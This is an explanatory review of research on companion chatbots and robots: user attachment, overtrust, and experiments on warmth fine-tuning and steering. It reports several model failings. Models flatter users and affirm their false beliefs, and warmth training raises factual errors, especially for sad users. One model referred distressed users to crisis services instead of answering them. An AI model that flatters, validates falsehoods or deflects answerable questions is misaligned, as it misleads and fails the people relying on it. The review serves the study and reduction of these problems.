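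People who made the chatbots a larger part of their daily lives at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later. By then, they also used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Neither using a chatbot mainly for companionship nor confiding in it clearly predicted who would continue, so people may have kept using the chatbots more out of habit than closeness.

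Among the 331 who continued, the number who mentioned companionship when describing the relationship rose from 173 to 217. But the share who described the chatbot as a supportive companion hardly changed, from 40% to 42%, and about as many still called it a tool or assistant. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who remained heavy users tended to have lower well-being and spend less time with other people. Trust was not among the survey's main measures, so the results don't establish how much heavy users believed what the chatbots told them.

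Another study suggests that people's responses to a chatbot depend in large part on what they bring to it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI about their own companions. They then asked some of these users to talk once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a plain chatbot with no name or personality of its own. The first week had 110 participants, and the fourth had 84.

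People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly. At first they viewed the two quite differently, but from the third week their views of Study Bot moved closer to those of their own companion. This may be because people get used to almost any chatbot that listens. It may also be partly because 26 people left, if those who liked Study Bot least left first. The questionnaires covered attachment and dependence in detail but included no trust scale.

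### Whether these ties are attachments

Kirk's and Hwang's teams both describe what they measured as attachment. Other psychologists think researchers use the word too freely. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. They examined whether 12 studies of robots and chatbots had found all four functions of an attachment: closeness, a safe haven, a secure base and distress at separation.

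They concluded that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies do not establish true attachment. The studies also do not establish a distinct behavioural addiction, which would require people to lose control of their use, neglect other parts of their lives or continue despite real harm. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is a benefit of many relationships, but it does not meet all four conditions.

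The review shows that proof of such attachments is lacking, but they may still exist. It is also less thorough than its conclusion might suggest. The records of the original search were lost, so the team rechecked every source, dropped two and added one they had overlooked. They do not present the 12 as a complete set, and the search stopped at 2025. Newer research may change the conclusion on addiction in particular. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study that found some people develop addictive patterns of use that affect their daily lives.

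Julian De Freitas of Harvard argues for calling these ties attachments. According to Harvard's summary of his argument, people can become attached to pets, celebrities and objects, and a chatbot, unlike celebrities and objects, answers them. It is also always available, keeps affirming its user and is unlikely to reject them. In one study, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant rated it below their human relationships.

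*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update alters their companion's personality. The app still works, and the new version may be just as friendly, so these users seem to have wanted one particular companion. This resembles the preference that AIBO's owners showed and that Khan and Blagrove look for. It is better evidence of a bond than high closeness ratings, which could come from people with few close relationships.

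The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much evidence the word "attachment" requires, and less about what has happened. Some users clearly miss a machine, and some turn to one for comfort. There is much less evidence that a chatbot acts as a secure base and makes someone braver in the rest of life. Hwang and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. If three weekly conversations with a plain chatbot can draw responses similar to those a long-standing companion draws, their questionnaires may partly measure how a person responds to chatbots in general.

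Whether a user is truly attached to a chatbot matters only a little for trust, because even true attachment implies trusting the chatbot only for comfort. For example, someone could grieve for a lost companion and still check every fact it gave them.

### Older people and chatbots that seem human

Most users in these chatbot studies were fairly young. The median age in the first Character.AI survey was 27. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a study of 140 people in Singapore aged 60 to 89. They talked with Ami Chat, a voice chatbot, and then said whether they would use a social chatbot in daily life.

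People were more willing to use the chatbot if they felt able to operate it, if its responses seemed genuine, and if talking to it felt like talking to a friend. Those who found it more human-like were less willing to use it. Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, concludes that people may want chatbots that interact well but "not chatbots that pretend to be people".

That is a sensible principle, but the study supports it only indirectly. All participants used the same chatbot, which had a cartoon avatar of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman and spoke in short, colloquial phrases, so there was no comparison with a version that was open about being a machine. The participants who saw it as more human-like may also have differed from the others in many ways. If the analysis considered all these impressions together, as is usual in studies of this type, the result for human-likeness compares people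 who found the chatbot equally genuine and friendly. The remaining differences in human-likeness may mostly reflect qualities that people find odd or misleading.

The study measured people's intention to use a chatbot, not their actual use over the following months, and an intention to use one for company is weak evidence of trust in its answers. Still, the result gives designers reason to question the assumption that an older person will welcome a machine more if it seems more like a grandchild.

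### Who stays, and which comes first

In long studies, average trust or closeness can rise simply because people with lower scores quit, even if nobody's feelings change. Suppose 100 people start using a companion, and half of them rate their trust in it at 5 out of 7 and the other half at 3, for an average of 4. If 25 of the less trusting people quit within six months and nobody's trust changes, the average among those who remain rises to 4.33.

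Many of the samples also leave out people who never liked the machine. The families who used Luka had chosen to buy it, and everyone in Hwang and colleagues' study already used an AI companion. Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked with at least three of its chatbots.

However, enthusiastic users can also drop out of studies. In the Character.AI survey, those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to answer the second survey, as were those with higher well-being. Most of the dropouts had left the website where the researchers recruited them, possibly for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their results for such differences, but adjustment cannot fully replace the missing answers.

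Random assignment with few dropouts is a better solution. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 155 of 183 people completed 21 days. About 12 people dropped out of the chatbot group and 16 out of the comparison group. When dropouts are this few and similar in number across groups, they are unlikely to explain a large difference between the groups.

Besides selection, another problem is that trust may lead to closeness. *Generative Confidants (2026)* describes interviews with people who had used AI for emotional support. Eleven of them said that as they came to trust the AI, they used it more often, sometimes daily, and grew closer to it. One described picking up the phone almost automatically after six months. Similarly, a study covered in Petrova's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (2025) suggests that the bond rests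 more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

Lewicki's and Rousseau's models predict this order for people. But people's memories of which came first are not very reliable, so the interviews can't establish the order.

Trust and closeness may also reinforce each other. In the Character.AI survey, heavy use predicted more companionship a year later, and early companionship predicted heavier use. Researchers could look for a similar pattern by asking the same users about trust and closeness every month and checking whether a rise in one usually comes before a rise in the other. They would also need to record how often the chatbot was right, because an update that made it more accurate could raise trust first and closeness later.

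## When friendly machines are trusted more than they deserve

Most of the long-term studies didn't record how often the machine was right, so they can't show whether people trusted it too much. Experiments can, because the researchers decide when the machine makes a mistake. In the best-known of these experiments, people trusted a robot too much even though it wasn't designed to be friendly, so friendliness isn't the only cause of overtrust.

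### Following a robot that had just got lost

For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues asked volunteers to follow a robot to a conference room. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. Most of the volunteers were students. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which in some cases went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers read a magazine article, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building.

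In the mock emergency that Khan cites, all 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. They could instead have left through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs. Thirteen people is a small sample, so the true rate of following among people who have seen such a robot fail could be as low as about 75%, but that would still be high.

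Another 16 volunteers took part in smaller follow-ups. Some of them saw the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down, but they still followed it when the alarm went off. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the safe route they already knew.

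Nobody had bonded with this robot, and Robinette and colleagues suggest that it became an authority figure for people under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have guessed that they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. Someone who thinks the fire is fake risks nothing by following the robot, so following it isn't evidence of trust by Mayer and colleagues' definition.

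In computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This fits the explanation about time pressure, but it also fits the one about politeness, since a robot on a screen is easier to ignore. Team member Alan Wagner has continued this research and still concluded, in a talk listed in the University of Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), that people tend to overtrust robots. People could therefore overtrust a robot even if its designer removed every friendly feature. To find out whether friendliness makes overtrust worse, researchers have to compare friendly and plain machines that make the same mistakes.

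### Chatbots that give false answers in a friendly way

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) compared more and less conversational AI answers in a preregistered experiment. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a prepared set, and the assistant gave a false answer in one of the two styles. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

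McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the assistant's false answers more credible when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation weakening the common belief that machines lack a human touch. Sundar adds that a reply to a person's exact question seems tailored to them. McVerry doesn't report how large the effect was. Because all the assistant's answers were false, the experiment can't show whether conversation made people worse at telling true claims from false ones or more inclined to believe everything.

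In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. For each question, a chatbot gave its answer first, and participants then chose their own from four options. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Its warm and neutral versions gave the same answers, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

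The published results are in log-odds, which the table converts to ratios. A ratio of 2 means that the warm chatbot doubled the odds.

| What people did | Odds with the warm chatbot relative to the neutral one | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with a correct answer | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Answered correctly overall | 1.2 | 0.225 |

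If half of users would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, a ratio of 2.1 means that about two-thirds would accept it from the warm one. The study emphasises that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. But the effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, and the two *p*-values are just either side of 0.05. The more natural interpretation is that warmth made people agree more in general, though even that is uncertain because the effect on agreement across all answers wasn't significant (*p* = 0.077).

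More agreement with wrong answers did not clearly make people less accurate, partly because someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of the two other wrong options. The analysis may also understate the effect of warmth because it controlled for people's trust in chatbots, which they reported after the experiment. If the warm chatbot raised that trust, the analysis removed that part of its effect.

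The chatbot's manner also had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Most people did the same thing for every question, with 82 consulting ordinary websites for all six and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

### Enjoyment and perceived risk

Friendliness might also affect trust by making a machine enjoyable, so that people think less about its risks. Andrew Chen and his colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, described in the University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link with perceived risk, so the two were connected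 mainly through enjoyment.

Chen suggests that people use their feelings as a shortcut when they can't assess the technology itself. That could well be true, but a survey taken at one time can't establish it. People who aren't worried about security may instead enjoy their assistant more and notice its human-like side. The survey also can't show that anyone was wrong about the risk, despite the word "disregard" in the university's headline. A user might stop worrying about who can hear her conversations without becoming more confident in the assistant's medical answers.

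### Training a model to sound warmer

In all these studies, the friendly machine was no less accurate than the plain one, or the researchers had fixed its answers in advance. But when developers make a real chatbot friendlier, they might also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five language models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama.

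Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then used the rewritten conversations for *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on new examples. To check that the models had become warmer, they compared how likely each reply would be after "My friend said" and after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

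The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) compares each model's answers to questions with known answers before and after warmth training. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. After the training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. For example, most models will say that coughing can't stop a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and describe its supposed benefits.

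The paper's abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any of these averages. A better summary for plain questions is the overall average of 7.4 points. The rise was larger when the researchers added a sentence in which the user sounded sad:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors from the warm model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
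| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and neither did users writing as though they had a relationship with the model. Unhappy users may therefore be at more risk than attached ones, although someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort may be both.

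*Sycophancy* means agreeing with whatever the user believes, right or wrong. It is a particular problem in a warm model because users who already hold a false belief are the least likely to notice the error. If a user wrongly thinks her evening pill is safe with alcohol and the chatbot agrees, she has no obvious reason to look it up.

Several further tests suggest that warmth itself caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models were also just as likely to refuse harmful requests. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most importantly, when Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the resulting models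 did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, also tended to increase errors, but less strongly and less consistently.

This is strong evidence that one common way of making a model friendlier can make it less accurate. It's less clear which part of the friendliness causes the errors. The rewritten replies used informal language and words like "we", along with what Ibrahim and colleagues call validating language. A model that learns to tell people their feelings make sense might easily start telling them their beliefs are correct. A model that learned to use jokes and informal language but not validation might have made fewer errors.

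### Whether warmth or retraining caused the errors

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They point out that any fine-tuning can damage a model if the new examples differ from the questions it later answers. To measure that damage, they fine-tuned three small models on a larger set of ChatGPT conversations with the replies in their original tone. They also made a warm version and an adaptive one, whose tone depended on the topic.

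The table shows rough averages across the three models, calculated from the published scores on three of the tests Ibrahim and colleagues used, covering misconceptions, trivia and medicine.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on the original replies | 59% |
| Fine-tuned on warm replies | 60% |
| Fine-tuned on replies with a tone to suit the topic | 60% |

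Accuracy fell by about six points regardless of tone, so the warm style seems to explain none of the average loss for these small models on these tests.

Yet the cold models in the earlier study had the same kind of extra training and lost little or no accuracy. The results may differ because Shi and colleagues used smaller models, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rather than at least 32 billion. They also used almost ten times as many conversations, which gave the training more chance to reduce accuracy. Alternatively, a cold style may itself make models more accurate, because it is direct and concise, and this may have offset some of the accuracy lost to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the larger models on the original, unedited replies would be a good way to settle the question.

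Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set from material close to the test questions. Models fine-tuned on warm versions of this material lost less than one point of accuracy on average across the same three tests. This is the best evidence so far that a model can become warmer without getting more facts wrong, but it has two weaknesses. First, training on material close to a test should help a model whatever its tone. Second, on a counselling test, one of the three models became less empathetic and the other two improved only slightly, although the warm versions usually scored highest on other measures of empathy.

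Their results also contain evidence against constant warmth. One test measures whether a model contradicts its usual statements when a prompt pressures it to mislead. With the smaller training set, the average score fell from 50% to 35% for the warm versions but was 52% for the versions that adapted their tone to the topic. The adaptive versions also beat the warm ones by about 15 points with the larger set. The abstract's claim that warmth isn't the root cause is therefore too strong. Elsewhere, Shi and colleagues say more cautiously that both the training material and the tone contribute.

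They also tested how adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions affects accuracy. The remarks reduced accuracy on medical reasoning for five of the six models. The largest fall, from 43% to 29%, was in a Llama model that hadn't been trained to be warm. It sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering their questions. But on the test of whether models mislead under pressure, all six did better with the emotional remarks. Distress can therefore make a chatbot less useful even if it hasn't been trained to be friendly, and the harm isn't limited to agreeing with false beliefs.

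### Flattery without warmth, and warmth without flattery

Language models often flatter users even without special training in warmth. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One reason is that models learn partly from people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that match their own views. OpenAI had to reverse an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy.

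Agreeable behaviour and sycophancy also don't always go together. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models agreeable and disagreeable personas. The agreeable persona made some models much more sycophantic, including one of the Llama models that Ibrahim and colleagues studied. In others it made no difference or had the opposite effect. Developers therefore have to test a friendly persona on each model rather than assume it is safe or harmful.

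In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy inside a model. They worked mostly with Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and used steering vectors, the method Kirk and colleagues had used to make chatbots more or less relationship-seeking. The vectors for warmth and sycophancy pointed in similar directions, so steering the model away from one trait tended to reduce the other.

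On their scales, the model initially scored 85 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering it away from sycophancy lowered these scores to 46 and 26.5. Adding warmth back in the usual way raised warmth only to 30. Making the warmth and sycophancy directions mathematically independent raised it to 43 instead, with sycophancy at 51.5. The second method partly succeeded, leaving the model much less sycophantic but also less warm than it was at first. A newer model might allow a cleaner separation of the two traits.

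These experiments on accuracy and sycophancy all used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots. Better models could still have the same basic difficulty if they learn from people who prefer agreement, but they might also be better at comforting someone while correcting them.

### How the two effects add up

A friendly manner can affect both how often a machine is wrong and how often people notice. Suppose a plain assistant makes 10 errors in 100 answers and its users catch half of the errors, so they accept 5. If a warmer assistant makes 15 errors in 100 answers and its users catch only a third, they accept 10.

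Users would have accepted 7.5 errors if warmth had affected only the assistant's accuracy, and about 6.7 if it had affected only their own alertness. Together, the two changes double the number of accepted errors, though neither looks alarming by itself. These numbers are invented but not extreme. Five extra errors is fewer than Ibrahim and colleagues found on average, and a drop from catching half to catching a third is about what the warm chatbot's odds ratio of 2.1 implies.

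The example leaves out the correct answers that people reject. Suppose users reject one in five of the plain assistant's 90 correct answers, or 18. If warmth also doubles the odds that they accept a correct answer, roughly as it did in *The Decision to Verify*, they reject only one in nine of the warm assistant's 85, or about 9. Counting both wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, users make about 23 mistakes with the plain assistant and 19 with the warm one.

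So the friendlier assistant could be better overall even though people accept twice as many of its errors. That tradeoff might be good for trivia questions, but it would be terrible for questions about chemotherapy, where believing one false claim can do far more harm than doubting several true ones.

### Helping people notice errors

Designers can try to reduce overtrust by having a machine state its uncertainty, as Khan recommends. In the mock fire, telling people beforehand that the robot had broken down didn't stop them following it, but errors during the emergency made them question it, which suggests that timing matters. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small icon warning that information might be incorrect also didn't reduce trust. A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help people decide which ones to doubt. A doll that says "I'm not sure about tomorrow's weather"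 but gives pill reminders without hedging would be more useful, provided it is more reliable about pills.

Checking seems to work better than a general warning. Liao and Sundar gave some people a button for checking whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. Some had to press it before continuing, and others could choose whether to. Trust fell only among those who pressed it, including nearly half of the people who had a choice. People who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, so the required button is the fairer test. Requiring a check after every answer would irritate people, so designers might do better to reserve it for answers about health or money.

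The button led people to a page designed to give a clear verdict, but ordinary web searches are less helpful. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants had a search button beside the chatbot, but visiting more ordinary websites did not make them more accurate. Sources conflict on the questions they were asked, so a search could easily turn up support for the wrong answer. People who generally consulted more AI sources, such as a second chatbot, did better, though this was a correlation. People who knew more about chatbots were also better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, even though they didn't check more often.

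Telling people that a machine is a machine is worth doing for the sake of honesty, but it may do little to reduce overtrust. Everyone in the mock fire knew they were following a robot. The label on its side, "Emergency Guide Robot", may have made it seem better qualified than it was. A more useful disclosure would cover what the machine is reliable at, who controls it, and whether anyone is paying for its recommendations.

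Finally, designers can limit warmth to where it helps. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini different instructions. When they told the model to be warm all the time, its score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings but direct about facts, it scored higher than with any of the seven other instructions they tried. But people mix feelings and facts, as when a frightened patient asks about a dose. A sensible reply would acknowledge her fear in one sentence and give the dose in the next, without letting sympathy change the answer.

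### How much warmth a useful machine needs

Removing warmth altogether would also have drawbacks. Shi and colleagues note that a model that is too cold may fail people who want emotional support. People may also stop using a cold machine, and then it can't help them. They send less money to an AI they think is self-interested, and may be just as reluctant to take its advice.

Suppose 100 people receive a plain reminder robot that is right 98% of the time, and another 100 receive a warm one that is right 96% of the time. After six months, 50 people still use the plain robot and 80 still use the warm one. On a typical day, the plain robot gives 49 people a correct reminder and 1 person a wrong one, while the warm robot gives about 77 a correct reminder and 3 a wrong one. Whether the warm robot is better depends on how much worse a wrong reminder is than none.

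This argument is weakest in assuming that warmth keeps people using a machine. The Kansas survey supports that assumption a little, since people who enjoyed their voice assistant were less inclined to give it up. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the friendlier chatbots more engaging at first, and most of that advantage had gone by the end of a month. A robot that just listens and answers politely may also keep nearly as many users as one that claims to love them.

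Developers' guidelines generally call for warmth and forbid flattery. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, which sets out how its models should behave, says they should be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic has said it wants its Claude models to have a "warm relationship" with users. The same version of the Model Spec also says that models should not flatter people or agree with them all the time. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out sycophancy and says that Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while caring that the person has other sources of support.

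These are reasonable aims, but a model may not follow its developer's guidelines. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* recommends that tests of any change of persona also measure factual accuracy and the tendency to affirm false beliefs. To do this, developers could ask a model the same medical question many times, with and without a sad remark and a mistaken guess from the user, and publish how often the answer changes. For a companion robot, they could also record whether its owners catch its mistakes as often in the sixth month as in the first.
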